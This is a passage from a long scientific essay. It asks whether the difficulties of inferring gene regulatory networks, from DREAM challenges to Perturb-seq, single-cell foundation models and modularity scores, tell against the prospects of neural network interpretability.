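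- **Z regulates Y, and Y regulates X.** Y = 0.5Z + noise, and X = 0.8Y + noise.
- **Y regulates both X and Z.** X = 0.8Y + noise, and Z = 0.5Y + noise.

In each network, X and Z are connected only through Y, so their correlation is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the noise follows a normal distribution, all three networks produce the same distribution of measurements, so further observation cannot distinguish them.

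Observation can rule out some networks. For example, a correlation between X and Z rules out the network in which they are independent of each other and both regulate Y. Networks with three edges can also reproduce the correlations, and inference methods usually reject them only because they are more complicated. *Identification of marginal causal relationships in gene networks* describes the general problem that several kinds of inference method yield a class of indistinguishable networks, which takes a lot of data from interventions to narrow.

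In this example, one intervention is enough. An experimenter raises Y by one standard deviation from outside, overriding whatever normally controls it, and watches the other two genes:

| True network | Change in X | Change in Z |
|---|---|---|
| X regulates Y, and Y regulates Z | None | +0.5 |
| Z regulates Y, and Y regulates X | +0.8 | None |
| Y regulates both X and Z | +0.8 | +0.5 |

Which networks an experimenter can tell apart depends on which gene they change. Raising X would change Y and Z if X regulates Y, but it would change neither in the other two networks, so it wouldn't distinguish those two from each other. The DREAM5 data contained few interventions on particular transcription factors. *Experimental noise cutoff boosts inferability of transcriptional networks in large-scale gene-deletion studies* reports that disabling too few genes limits how many links any algorithm can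 infer.

### What disabling every gene leaves open

The DREAM4 teams had data from disabling every gene in turn, but these data did not determine the wiring. Siegenthaler and Gunawan worked out which edges such experiments could confirm if there were no noise. Disabling a gene changes its indirect targets as well as its direct ones, so the experiments cannot distinguish a cascade from a feed-forward loop. If X affects Z through Y, the data can neither confirm nor rule out a direct edge from X to Z. Feedback loops of three or more genes cause a similar problem. Disabling any gene in the loop changes all the others, which hides the order in which they regulate one another.

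On average, the experiments could not confirm 71.2% of the true edges in the 100-gene networks. They could confirm 93 of 176 true edges in the most favourable network, but only 35 of 195 in the least favourable, where 2,340 possible edges, most of them false, remained undecided.

Siegenthaler and Gunawan call their estimate pessimistic. They left out the time series and considered which genes responded but not how much. The size of a response can help because, in a linear network where X affects Z only through Y, the effect of X on Z equals its effect on Y multiplied by Y's effect on Z, so any difference points to another route from X to Z. But they also left out noise, and including it would leave more edges undecided.

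The teams' false edges fit this analysis well. The experiments could not rule out about 60% of the false edges drawn by the better methods, compared with about 20% of those drawn by the poorer methods. Only about 12% of all false pairs were impossible to rule out, so the better methods were mostly drawing edges to genes that were downstream.

The edges that teams missed are less convincing evidence. The experiments could not confirm 70% to 80% of them, but they also could not confirm 71.2% of all true edges, so teams were only slightly more likely to miss an edge if the experiments couldn't confirm it. Many of the misses must have had other causes, such as noise or weak methods.

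A biologist who knew the complete wiring would still not know which edges raise a gene's activity and which lower it. If two transcription factors and their shared target all rise together, at least one factor is probably an activator, but it could be either. According to *Inferring the role of transcription factors in regulatory networks*, measuring every gene in *E. coli* could settle at most 40.8% of these roles, even with the wiring known.

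### Causes missing from the measurements

DREAM5's microarrays recorded messenger RNA levels, but even in *E. coli*, a transcription factor's activity can change while its messenger RNA level stays the same. For example, copper activates the protein made from *cueR*, so the protein's targets can respond without any change in the amount of *cueR* messenger RNA.

In *E. coli gene regulatory networks are inconsistent with gene expression data* (2018), Larsen, Röttger and colleagues compared the DREAM5 measurements with 4,503 edges established by experiment. If a transcription factor's messenger RNA level were a good guide to its activity, activators would correlate positively with their targets and repressors negatively.

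| Average correlation with targets | Activators | Repressors |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | 0.21 | −0.23 |
| *E. coli*, all known edges | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| *E. coli*, targets with one known regulator | 0.20 | 0.19 |

The simulated data behaved as expected, but in the real bacterium repressors rose and fell with their targets almost as much as activators did. Larsen and colleagues also counted how often none of a target's known regulators could explain its response, for example when its only regulator was an activator that rose while the target did not. The *E. coli* network had 148,959 such mismatches. Randomly rewiring the network typically raised the count by only 1.6%, and swapping whole sets of measurements between genes lowered it by 0.3%. In the simulated network, the same changes raised the count by 52% and 73%.

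Larsen and colleagues conclude that one cannot expect a causal relationship between the expression of transcription factors and that of their targets. Biologists had separate evidence for the known edges, such as tests of whether a protein binds near a gene, so this result doesn't mean the edges are false. More likely, messenger RNA is a poor guide to a transcription factor's activity. Larsen and colleagues suggest several reasons: other molecules switch transcription factors on and off, protein levels follow messenger RNA only loosely, and targets sometimes respond after a delay.

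These findings seem to conflict with Marbach and colleagues' report that transcription factors and their targets do correlate in *E. coli*. But Larsen and colleagues also found an average correlation of 0.12 for known pairs, compared with 0.02 for all possible pairs. That difference may be enough for methods to perform better than chance, while providing far less information than the simulated data did.

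Unmeasured causes can also produce false edges. If Y regulates both X and Z but is unmeasured, X and Z still have a correlation of 0.4 that no measured gene explains. *Transcriptome data are insufficient to control false discoveries in regulatory network inference* (2024) describes a method that estimates how many of its predicted edges are false, allowing for indirect regulation, nonlinear responses and gaps in the gold standard. Even so, more of the edges were false than the method had estimated, which suggests, according to the paper, that unmeasured causes are a major source of error.

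Fang and colleagues found signs of three such causes in their *E. coli* data. The three causes mostly affected measurements from one laboratory, perhaps because that laboratory grew the bacteria on a different food source. A method that doesn't allow for this could mistake a difference between laboratories for regulation.

### Gaps in the gold standard

Suppose half the edges in a predicted network are real, but the gold standard contains only half of those. The real edges it omits are counted as errors, so the measured precision is 25% instead of 50%.

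Gaps of this size are realistic. Fang and colleagues cite experiments that used chromatin immunoprecipitation (ChIP), which finds where a protein binds to DNA. Each study increased the number of known binding sites for a transcription factor by between 74% and 400%, so the earlier lists had contained between a fifth and just over half of the sites now known. Not every binding site affects a gene, so the gaps in the lists of edges may be smaller.

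The network that Fang and colleagues assembled still had large gaps. For 21 experiments in which researchers had disabled one or two transcription factors, they tried to trace each affected gene back to a disabled factor through known edges. They succeeded for 26% of the affected genes in the network on average, and 63% in the best case.

But incomplete gold standards cannot explain all the errors. Inference methods also made errors on simulated networks, whose gold standards were complete, and 30 of the 53 new predictions that Marbach and colleagues tested in the laboratory failed.

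### Predicting without knowing the parameters

A model of a regulatory network also needs parameters, such as the rates at which a cell makes proteins and breaks them down. These can be even harder to identify than edges. Suppose a cell makes p molecules of a protein per hour, and each molecule breaks down at a rate of d per hour. The amount of protein settles at p/d. If a biologist measures a steady amount of 10, p and d could be 10 and 1, or 1,000 and 100. Doubling p would double the amount of protein in both cases, but the protein would reach its new level a hundred times faster in the second, so the biologist cannot predict the speed of the response from the steady amount alone.

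*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) found a milder form of this problem in all 17 models it examined. The models covered processes such as cell division and daily rhythms, and had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. Changing some combinations of parameters greatly affected a model's behaviour, while changing others had almost no effect. In all but one of the models, the combination with the least effect typically had to change more than 1,000 times as far, on a logarithmic scale, as the one with the greatest effect to alter behaviour by the same amount. Gutenkunst and colleagues call such models sloppy.

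One of these models describes how cells respond to growth factors. An earlier team had fitted its 48 parameters to 68 measurements, and every parameter remained uncertain by a factor of more than 50. Yet the fitted model gave precise predictions of how the cells would respond to interventions, such as the activity of the protein ERK after a drug blocked part of the network, and experiments confirmed some of them. The predictions were precise because the measurements had fixed the few combinations of parameters that mattered to them.

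Measuring the parameters one by one would have been much less efficient than fitting them to data. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated that biologists would need to know all 24 relevant parameters to within about 25% to predict ERK's activity as precisely. A rough estimate of even one rate could make the prediction useless. Better data for fitting would not necessarily reveal the parameters either. Even with error-free equations and 100 times as many data points as parameters, many parameters in most of the models would still be uncertain by more than 100%.

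Biologists can therefore sometimes predict the effects of an intervention without identifying a system's parameters. This may not hold when the wiring is unknown, because Gutenkunst and colleagues took each model's equations as given. They also warn that a successful model can be wrong in important ways, such as having one pathway where the real cell has two in parallel. Such a model might predict well until an experimenter blocks only one of the two.

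### How the obstacles change in a trained network

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that neural networks should be a good deal easier to understand than biological systems, because they are closed, deterministic and built by people. Olah had made a more detailed case in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay on why he found his job so much easier than a neuroscientist's. Most of the advantages he lists also apply to a comparison with gene networks:

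| Obstacle in gene networks | In a trained network |
|---|---|
| Too few conditions | A researcher can run millions of inputs, and can read the weights without inferring them |
| Regulators that vary together | Neurons also vary together, but a researcher can set each one separately |
| Causes nobody measured | A researcher can record every activation, without noise |
| Incomplete gold standard | The weights are a complete record of the connections |

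Olah adds that researchers everywhere can study exactly the same network. He and his colleagues all know one particular neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector, for instance, and can build on one another's work. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting biological neuron can't share it this way and will soon lose access to it.

Image classifiers also reuse the same weights at every position in an image, so there are far fewer distinct neurons to study. By Olah's count, the early layers of InceptionV1 have about 1,000 distinct neurons, while the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons.

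The wiring of a trained network is known. Researchers can also calculate exactly how attention in a language model links the tokens of any sentence. The difficulty is working out what the parts mean, such as what a neuron's activation represents.

Olah's example is a neuron that activates when a picture contains a dog's head. It might respond to the whole head, to an ear, to the way the fur parts, or to something unrelated that often appears alongside dogs. In ordinary photographs these occur together, so they are as hard to separate as transcription factors that vary together. Olah considered this worse than the usual problem of telling correlation from causation, because researchers don't know all the things a neuron might be detecting.

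Researchers can at least make their own inputs. In feature visualization, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it to make a chosen neuron more active. If a complete dog's head emerges, the neuron probably responds to the whole head, and if only an eye emerges, it probably responds mainly to eyes. Researchers also constrain the image to keep it recognisable, which affects what appears. Even when researchers know what individual neurons respond to, different circuits may explain the same behaviour equally well.

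Reverse-engineering a network would be much harder without access to its internal parts. In biologically informed neural networks, some neurons stand for biological pathways, and genes connect only to the pathways they belong to. Biologists often read the weights and activations of these networks as evidence about the pathways. *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* (2026) tests this practice with a "teacher" network whose weights are known. A "student" network with identical wiring was trained to reproduce the teacher's outputs, using data without noise. The student could match the outputs perfectly and still have different weights and pathway activations. This happened across several types of task and network depths.

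Suppose, for example, that a gene with activity g belongs to two pathways, and the network adds their activations to produce its output. If the gene contributes 3g through one pathway and g through the other, it adds 4g to the output. Swapping the two contributions gives the same output, so measuring the output cannot determine which pathway carries more of the gene's effect.

The failure is sometimes only partial. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* describes a network that predicts the growth of plant buds from genetic data. Although the network was not trained on the pathways themselves, three of its four pathway neurons closely tracked the substances they stood for, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93 (ignoring sign). The fourth had a correlation of only 0.15. When the researchers also trained the network on the intermediate substances, all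 four correlations were strong.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over the student because they can inspect the teacher's weights and activations. But the same problem would arise if they tried to explain a model by training a more readable one to copy its outputs, because the copy could give the right answers by a different method.

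## What large-scale gene knockouts added

Inference methods did much better on *E. coli* when they used experiments that intervened on known genes, but DREAM5 contained few of these. Systems biology may therefore have struggled only because it had too few interventions. Biologists can now seriously test that idea by disabling thousands of human genes, one per cell, and measuring how the other genes respond.

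### How Perturb-seq works

Perturb-seq combines CRISPR, a technique for targeting chosen genes, with sequencing of individual cells. Replogle, Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq*, applied it to every active gene in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers engineered the cells to make a protein that blocks transcription. A short piece of RNA, called a guide, directs the protein to its target gene.
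2. They made guides for thousands of genes and used a virus to deliver them to one large pool of cells, aiming for one target gene per cell.
3. They grew the cells for about a week.
4. They sequenced each cell's messenger RNA together with its guide, which showed which gene the protein was blocking in that cell.
5. They compared the cells that shared a target with control cells, whose guides had no target.

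Blocking a gene this way is called a knockdown, which is milder than a knockout because some messenger RNA remains. In K562 cells, the target's messenger RNA typically fell by 85.5%. The main screen covered 9,866 genes, and the researchers ran smaller screens in K562 and in RPE1, a retinal cell line. In total, they kept data from more than 2.5 million cells, typically over 100 per target.

About 31% of the knockdowns detectably changed the cell's overall pattern of gene activity, compared with 2% of the controls. The data were very useful for learning what genes do. Replogle and colleagues picked ten poorly understood genes whose knockdowns had effects like those of disrupting the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery. Direct tests showed that nine of them were needed to make ribosomes. But grouping genes by their effects doesn't require knowing which gene acts directly on which.

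### From responses to edges

Knocking down a gene affects the genes it regulates directly and also genes further downstream, so a response doesn't by itself show direct regulation. In *Gene regulatory network structure informs the distribution of perturbation effects*, Aguirre, Spence and colleagues (2025) examined 5,247 genes that Replogle and colleagues had both targeted and measured. They found 865,719 pairs in which knocking down one gene affected the other. If all these effects were direct, the average gene would have about 165 direct regulators.

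Aguirre and colleagues then simulated 1,920 networks of 2,000 genes. The ones that best resembled the real data had only about two to four regulators per gene. Across all the simulations, knocking out a direct regulator changed a gene's activity by more than 0.7% in 77.3% of cases, compared with 21.5% for knocking out a gene with no edge to it. Even so, 98.5% of effects above this size were indirect, because far more pairs of genes lack an edge than have one. With four regulators per gene, for example, a network of 2,000 genes has 8,000 edges and almost four million pairs without one. At the rates above, the edges would produce about 6,200 effects and the other pairs about 860,000.

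Many of these effects would be too small to detect in a real cell, and the largest effects are more often direct. Knockouts also predicted edges better than gene co-expression did in every simulated network. Interventions therefore help, but researchers still have to separate direct effects from indirect ones.

Before large intervention datasets existed, the main test of methods for inferring regulatory networks from single-cell data was BEELINE, which Pratapa and colleagues published in 2020. According to *Network methods for diagonal integration of unpaired single-cell multiomics data*, it compared methods on simulated networks, small models from the literature and known regulatory networks. Most did poorly. BEELINE used only cells without interventions, so it couldn't show whether intervention data would fix this.

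Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022), in *CausalBench*, took up that question with Replogle and colleagues' data. They used about 163,000 cells from each cell line, with 622 target genes in K562 and 383 in RPE1, and held back a fifth of the cells for scoring. Since nobody knows the true network, they scored the predictions in two ways:

- **Effect size.** For each predicted edge from A to B, they measured how far B's activity shifted between control cells and cells with A knocked down. If B fell by one unit in every cell, the distance would be 1. Higher averages are better.
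- **False omissions.** They sampled pairs with no predicted path from A to B and counted how often knocking down A changed B anyway. Lower rates are better.

Of the 12 methods, the four that used interventions did no better than the eight that ignored them. For example, GIES did not beat GES, the version of the same algorithm without interventions. GRNBoost, which predicts each gene's activity from that of the others, ranked first on K562. One reason was that most methods could not process so many genes at once. Chevalley and colleagues therefore split the genes into groups, which meant the methods could not detect some common causes.

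A public contest followed in 2023 (*The CausalBench challenge*, Chevalley, Sackett-Sanders and colleagues, 2023). The winning method treats strongly correlated gene pairs as provisional edges, then trains a classifier to refine them (*PSGRN*, Song, Deng and colleagues, 2026). It does benefit from interventions. Without them, 69.5% of its top 1,000 edges in K562 cells had a significant effect in the held-back cells, compared with 99.5% when it used all of them.

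However, this tests for effects rather than direct edges. An even simpler entry, Mean Difference, draws an edge wherever knocking down A changes B's average activity, and it slightly outperformed PSGRN on K562. The test was easy for Mean Difference because the held-back cells contained the same knockdowns as the training cells and the scoring measured the same shifts in average activity. Song and colleagues also checked PSGRN's top 5,000 pairs against databases of known interactions. Precision was 67% and recall 6% in K562, compared with 27% and 13% in RPE1. Many of the database entries record proteins that work together, so even a match may not be a regulatory edge.

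*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) shows most clearly where network inference fails. Sprengel and Velten tested six approaches, first on simulated networks with a knockdown of every gene. With ten genes and no measurement noise, the best method scored 0.92 out of 1 on a measure that favours precision. On 40-gene networks with realistic noise, the causal methods did worse than Mean Difference, which had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.62.

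They then tested the methods on real melanoma cells with 221 target genes. Even the two most similar networks from different methods shared only 4.8% of their combined edges. At least one network in each pair must therefore be mostly wrong, or both must be very incomplete. The real data averaged 160 cells per target. In simulations, the two best methods had needed a total of 2,800 cells for ten genes, and 4,400 for 40, before they were competitive.

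### Predicting interventions nobody has tried

A model that fails to recover a network's edges could still predict what an intervention will do, which is the second of the four standards of success. Researchers have trained large neural networks, called single-cell foundation models, on gene activity in millions of cells, partly in the hope of predicting the results of experiments nobody has run.

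*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep learning models. One task used data from an experiment that had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The models were trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of boosting the remaining 62 pairs. The baseline added the two single effects. For example, if boosting gene A raises another gene's expression by 2 on a logarithmic scale and boosting gene B raises it by 1, the baseline predicts that boosting both will raise it by 3. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the baseline.

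The baseline cannot predict interactions, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. The models were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicts no change.

In a second task, the models had to predict the effects of knocking down genes that were not in their training data. None consistently did better than predicting the average response to the training knockdowns. The average can be a good prediction if many knockdowns cause the same general reaction, such as slower growth. *Systema* reports much the same result on ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also report it in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*.

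The one consistent winner in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' second task was a linear model that had learned about the target genes from knockdowns in another dataset, usually from the other cell line. Training on data from interventions helped more than training on huge collections of undisturbed cells. Kernfeld came to a similar view after building PEREGGRN, another benchmark in which simple baselines usually worked best. In *Gene regulatory network inference is a venus fly trap for quants* (2025), he argues that modelling details won't matter until the data are adequate.

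Some of the dispute is about how to score predictions. Most knockdowns in the K562 screen had no detectable effect, so a model that predicts no change will often look accurate. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (2026) tested 13 methods and baselines on 25 datasets with 24 measures. Predictions matched the cells' measured gene activity most closely when the intervention had little effect, while measures based on changes in activity were more informative for large effects. PerturbNet was best at identifying which genes would change, both for unseen single-gene perturbations and for combinations. No method generalized consistently across cell types.

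*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) cites other recent benchmarks where foundation models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out". But the choice of measure can't fully explain the disagreement, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tried several other measures and got the same overall result.

Newer models have also trained on far more interventions. One is State, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026), State learned from 167 million undisturbed cells and over 100 million cells exposed to drugs or genetic changes, and it predicts how cells respond better than earlier published methods. Predictions can also help map regulatory networks. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes a model that predicts the results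 of knockdowns missing from an experiment. Network inference missed significantly fewer effects when these predictions were added to the real data.

Arc also runs the Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual contest in predicting how cells respond. Saram Consulting's *Representation Is Solved, Simulation Isn't* (2026) describes the 2026 round as zero-shot, meaning teams had no examples from the setting Arc used for testing. Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencers, announced in November that its BioInsight AI Lab had won. AiSeek's *Illumina's BioInsight AI Lab wins the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) reports about 1,500 competitors. The winning entry combined a new algorithm with Illumina's Billion Cell Atlas, which records the effects of CRISPR interventions in more than 200 cell lines.

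The winning score in the Arc virtual cell contest was 0.4399, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). According to the headline, the top seven teams all used real experiments to find answers. This fits the earlier finding that data from interventions matter more than model design. It also means that a high rank may partly reflect access to the right experiments. A contest like this can show that prediction is improving without showing that anyone has recovered the underlying regulatory network.

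### Looking for regulation inside the models

Foundation models such as scGPT and Geneformer might have learned which genes regulate which others, in a form researchers could read out. Both models use attention much as language models do, with genes in place of words, so strong attention from one gene to another might mean that the first regulates the second. Kendiukhov (2026) tested this idea with 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*.

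In the main test, he ranked genes by Geneformer's attention between each gene and the target of a knockdown, then checked whether the genes that responded ranked near the top. He compared this with ranking by correlation and by properties of each gene unrelated to the target, such as how much its activity varies from cell to cell. He scored each ranking by AUROC.

| Ranking based on | K562 | RPE1 |
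|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Correlation with the target | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| The gene's own variance | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| Three properties of the gene, combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change when attention is added to those three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

The variance ranking is the same whichever gene the experimenter knocks down, so it contains no information about which genes regulate which. It scores best because highly variable genes tend to respond to almost any perturbation. Adding attention to a predictor that already uses the three simple properties does not improve it. Researchers who reported only the 0.747 for RPE1, which is well above the score for correlation, could easily have mistaken it for evidence of regulatory relationships.

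Still, the models did encode some biology. In Geneformer's first layer, attention best matched known protein interactions (AUROC 0.64), while in a late layer it best matched known regulation (0.75). Nobody had trained the model to separate the two. It is unclear how much of the late-layer signal reflects regulation. Most of it remained after one check for similar expression, but in another analysis, about 76% of the match with known regulation disappeared after Kendiukhov controlled for properties of individual genes. However, seven of 18 transcription factors each showed a robust signal.

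Kendiukhov also removed the 50 of Geneformer's 324 attention heads that best matched known regulation. This did not significantly reduce the AUROC for predicting responses, but removing 20 random heads did, from 0.704 to 0.697. The drop was small and the test covered only Geneformer, but the result shows that a model component can match a biological database well without being important to the task a researcher cares about.

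In activation patching, researchers replace the activation of one part of a model with its value from another run and see how the output changes. If the parts acted separately, their individual effects would add up to the effect of changing them all together. In 10 of 16 comparisons in single-cell models, the sum differed from the total effect by more than measurement error could explain. The median gap was at least 72.5% of the total effect. Ranking parts by their individual effects could therefore be badly misleading. The sample was small and included only single-cell models, so the gap in a language model could be much larger or smaller.

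Not all of this counts against interpretability. Kendiukhov had no example of known wiring that his tests were sure to detect, and he notes that the models may store regulation somewhere other than in attention. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) suggests instead that such models often never learn the underlying mechanisms. The weak predictions reported by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues support this explanation. No method can recover wiring that a model hasn't learned, so these results are weak evidence about language models, which are very good at the task they were trained on.

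### Poor experiments or the wrong description?

Systems biology lacked more than the kind of interventions Perturb-seq provides, but these interventions are still limited. Most experiments change one gene at a time and leave some of its messenger RNA in place. They measure the cell once, days later, when indirect effects have had time to spread and other genes may have compensated. They usually miss changes in proteins. In Sprengel and Velten's simulations, noise and small samples were enough to make otherwise successful methods fail.

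The other possibility is that a list of edges is the wrong way to describe regulation. Replogle and colleagues measured how closely the effects of different knockdowns resembled one another, then compared these patterns of similarity across screens. The patterns in K562 cells on days six and eight had a correlation of 0.82, but those in K562 and RPE1 cells had a correlation of only 0.37. *Context Specificity in Causal Signaling Networks Revealed by Phosphoprotein Profiling* reports that in signalling, too, the effects of inhibiting a protein depended on the biological context. It may also be possible to predict responses without knowing the edges. *Fluctuation structure predicts genome-wide perturbation outcomes* describes a method that predicted responses to 4,288 single interventions from how genes vary together in undisturbed cells.

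These results don't rule out describing gene regulation as a list of edges, since each cell type could have its own list. The enormous number of effects doesn't rule it out either, because Aguirre and colleagues produced roughly similar patterns from simulated networks with a few regulators per gene. But simulations can't settle whether real regulation can be described this way, because their designers built them from edges.

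The sceptic's argument depends on which explanation is right, since only a basic failure of edge-by-edge description might carry over to trained networks. Three kinds of experiment could help to decide:

| Experiment | If poor data are the main problem | If edges are the wrong description |
|---|---|---|
| Measure many more cells, within hours of the intervention, including their proteins | Different methods converge on the same network | Methods still disagree, or new edges keep appearing without end |
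| Disable several genes at once | A network inferred from single genes predicts the combinations, once the rates are known | Errors grow with each added gene, even when noise is low |
| Repeat the interventions in other cell types | Differences follow from which transcription factors are active | The same active factors have different effects that no measured difference explains |

In the experiment on pairs of genes, only about 4% of the measured responses clearly departed from the sum of the two single effects. This is an encouraging first hint that the effects of combined interventions can often be predicted from single ones. But noise could have hidden smaller interactions, and boosting two genes may not reveal redundancy that disabling both would.

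## Whether biological modules exist

Even a complete list of edges would have thousands of entries, too many for a person to follow. Biologists have therefore tried to divide regulatory networks into modules that they can study separately. Interpretability researchers rely on a similar division when they study one circuit at a time. If cells have no modules, biologists could not have explained them piece by piece even with better experiments, and the sceptic could attribute systems biology's troubles to the networks themselves.

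### Four kinds of module

Biologists use the word "module" in at least four senses:

| Kind | What makes a group a module | How a biologist looks for one |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Its parts have many connections to one another and few to the rest | Search the wiring diagram for dense groups |
| Functional | It does one job, separable from the jobs of other groups | Start from a job and trace the parts it needs |
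| Dynamical | It produces one behaviour over time, such as switching or oscillating | Run the group alone and see if the behaviour remains |
| Evolutionary | Its traits vary together, and separately from other traits | Compare individuals or species |

Leland Hartwell and colleagues contributed most to the functional sense, with an influential 1999 paper on modules. According to *Modular cell biology* (Del Vecchio, Ninfa and Sontag, 2008), Hartwell's group defined a module as a discrete entity with a relatively autonomous function. Its molecules are separated from those of other modules, either by location or because they react only with particular partners. The machinery that copies DNA is one example.

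Evolutionary modules should be common wherever there are structural ones. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* gives the usual reason, which is that a change to one part mostly affects its own structural module, so evolution can improve that module without disturbing the others.

In a car, the four kinds of modularity usually coincide. The radio has dense wiring inside and a few cables leading out, does one job, and behaves much the same on a workbench as in the dashboard. Engineers can also redesign it without changing the brakes. The four kinds coincide less often in cells. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, argue that many regulatory networks behave in a modular way without modular wiring.

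### What an investigator can ignore

The idea behind all four kinds is near decomposability. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. His example was a building whose rooms have thick walls, with thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Suppose every cubicle starts at a different temperature. Within hours, the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the rooms have nearly the same temperature too.

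Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes can ignore the other rooms. Over the next few days the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures, so the investigator can still ignore the individual cubicles in them. A biologist studying a nearly decomposable cell could likewise treat a module as isolated over short periods and replace the rest of the cell with a few slowly changing inputs over longer ones.

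*Network Analyses in Systems Biology* points out that this strategy works only if a part's behaviour depends mainly on its internal organisation and little on its surroundings. The philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson regard this condition as a working assumption that fails for some systems, possibly including networks with extensive feedback.

### A score for structural modules

Structural modules are the easiest kind to look for, because a computer can search for them in a wiring diagram. The usual score is called modularity, or Q, and comes from the physicists Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan. It is the fraction of edges that fall inside modules, minus the fraction that would do so if every part kept its number of edges but had random partners:

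Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²]

The sum runs over the modules. L is the number of edges inside a module, m is the number of edges in the whole network, and d is the number of edge ends attached to the module's parts. The network has 2m edge ends, so a random edge has both ends in the module with probability about (d/2m)².

Take two triangles joined by one edge. The network has seven edges and 14 edge ends. Each triangle has three edges inside it and seven edge ends, six from its own edges and one from the edge that joins them. If each triangle is a module,

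Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 6/7 − 1/2 ≈ 0.357

Other divisions score lower. Putting all six parts into one module gives 0, and moving one of the two joined corners into the other triangle's module gives 0.122. Programs that maximize Q search through divisions like these and keep the best one they find.

A high Q does not establish that a module has a function, or even that the network contains distinct groups. Suppose 12 genes form a ring, each connected only to its two neighbours. Every gene's position is equivalent. But if a program cuts the ring into three runs of four genes, nine of the 12 edges fall inside modules, and Q = 9/12 − 3 × (8/24)² ≈ 0.417. This is higher than the score for the two triangles, and four different ways of cutting the ring give the same score.

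Even when the groups are distinct, this calculation leaves out whether each edge raises or lowers a gene's activity, how strongly, and how fast, all of which also affect what a circuit does. *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* reports that at least 60% of the 104 possible wiring patterns for three genes can perform any one of the 64 simplest functions, so wiring alone is weak evidence of which of them a circuit performs.

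### Genes that cluster often share a role

To connect structural modules with functions, biologists have to check them against evidence that wasn't used to find them. Marbach and colleagues did this with the pooled DREAM5 networks for *E. coli* and *S. aureus*. Both networks divided into densely connected groups, and most groups contained an unusually large share of genes with known roles in one process, such as transporting iron or building the flagellum, the filament that bacteria swim with.

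The groups were probably more trustworthy than the individual edges. However, inference methods tend to connect genes whose activity rises and falls together, so the groups may mainly show that cells switch on the genes for a process together. That helps in guessing what an unknown gene does, but it is not evidence that the group would behave the same way in different surroundings.

A later DREAM challenge tested structural modules on a much larger scale. In *Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases*, Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues (2019) gave over 400 participants six networks of human genes or proteins, with the names hidden. Two networks recorded interactions between proteins, and one recorded signalling. The other three linked genes with, respectively, similar activity across 19,019 tissue samples, similar importance to the growth of 216 cancer cell lines, and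 a similar evolutionary history across 138 species. Using only the connections in the networks, teams had to find groups of 3 to 100 genes, with no gene in more than one group.

Nobody knows the correct modules, so the organisers scored modules against 180 genome-wide association studies. These studies search many people's DNA for variants that are more common in people with a certain disease or trait. A module earned a point if its genes, taken together, had stronger associations with at least one trait than the other genes in the network. Teams could see their scores on 76 of the studies while adjusting their methods, and the organisers kept the other 104 for the final ranking.

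The five best of the 42 methods each found 55 to 60 trait-associated modules across the six networks, and none of the others found more than 50. Some of the modules made very good biological sense. One, made by combining the teams' entries, had 25 genes and was associated with height. Separate evidence linked 40% of these genes to height or to inherited disorders of bone growth. The module had two dense halves, one for proteins that form collagen fibres and one for proteins that form elastic fibres, joined by proteins that cross-link the fibres. Another module, associated with rheumatoid arthritis, contained a pathway that an approved drug blocks.

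But the methods often found different modules. Within a network, only 46% of the trait-associated modules had a good match from another method, and across networks only 17% did. The average module had seven genes in some entries and 66 in others, and neither size scored better. A method's Q had a correlation of 0.45 with its score, so Q accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores (0.45² ≈ 0.2).

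Thirty-three methods used several networks together to find one set of modules. None did significantly better than the best single-network method, and the organisers declared no winner for that part of the challenge.

Choobdar and colleagues treat the disagreement as a reason to use several methods, because different methods find different useful modules. Some of the disagreement may also come from small modules nested inside larger ones, as in the height example, where a method could reasonably report either the whole module or its halves. The rules may have contributed too, because they let a team put each gene in only one module, so a gene that belongs to two would have to be left out of one of them.

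Both explanations are compatible with the claim that neighbouring genes often affect the same trait, but they make it hard to argue that a cell has one correct division into parts. The challenge also didn't test whether a module works independently, which an investigator needs to know before ignoring the rest of the network.

### Traits that almost every gene affects

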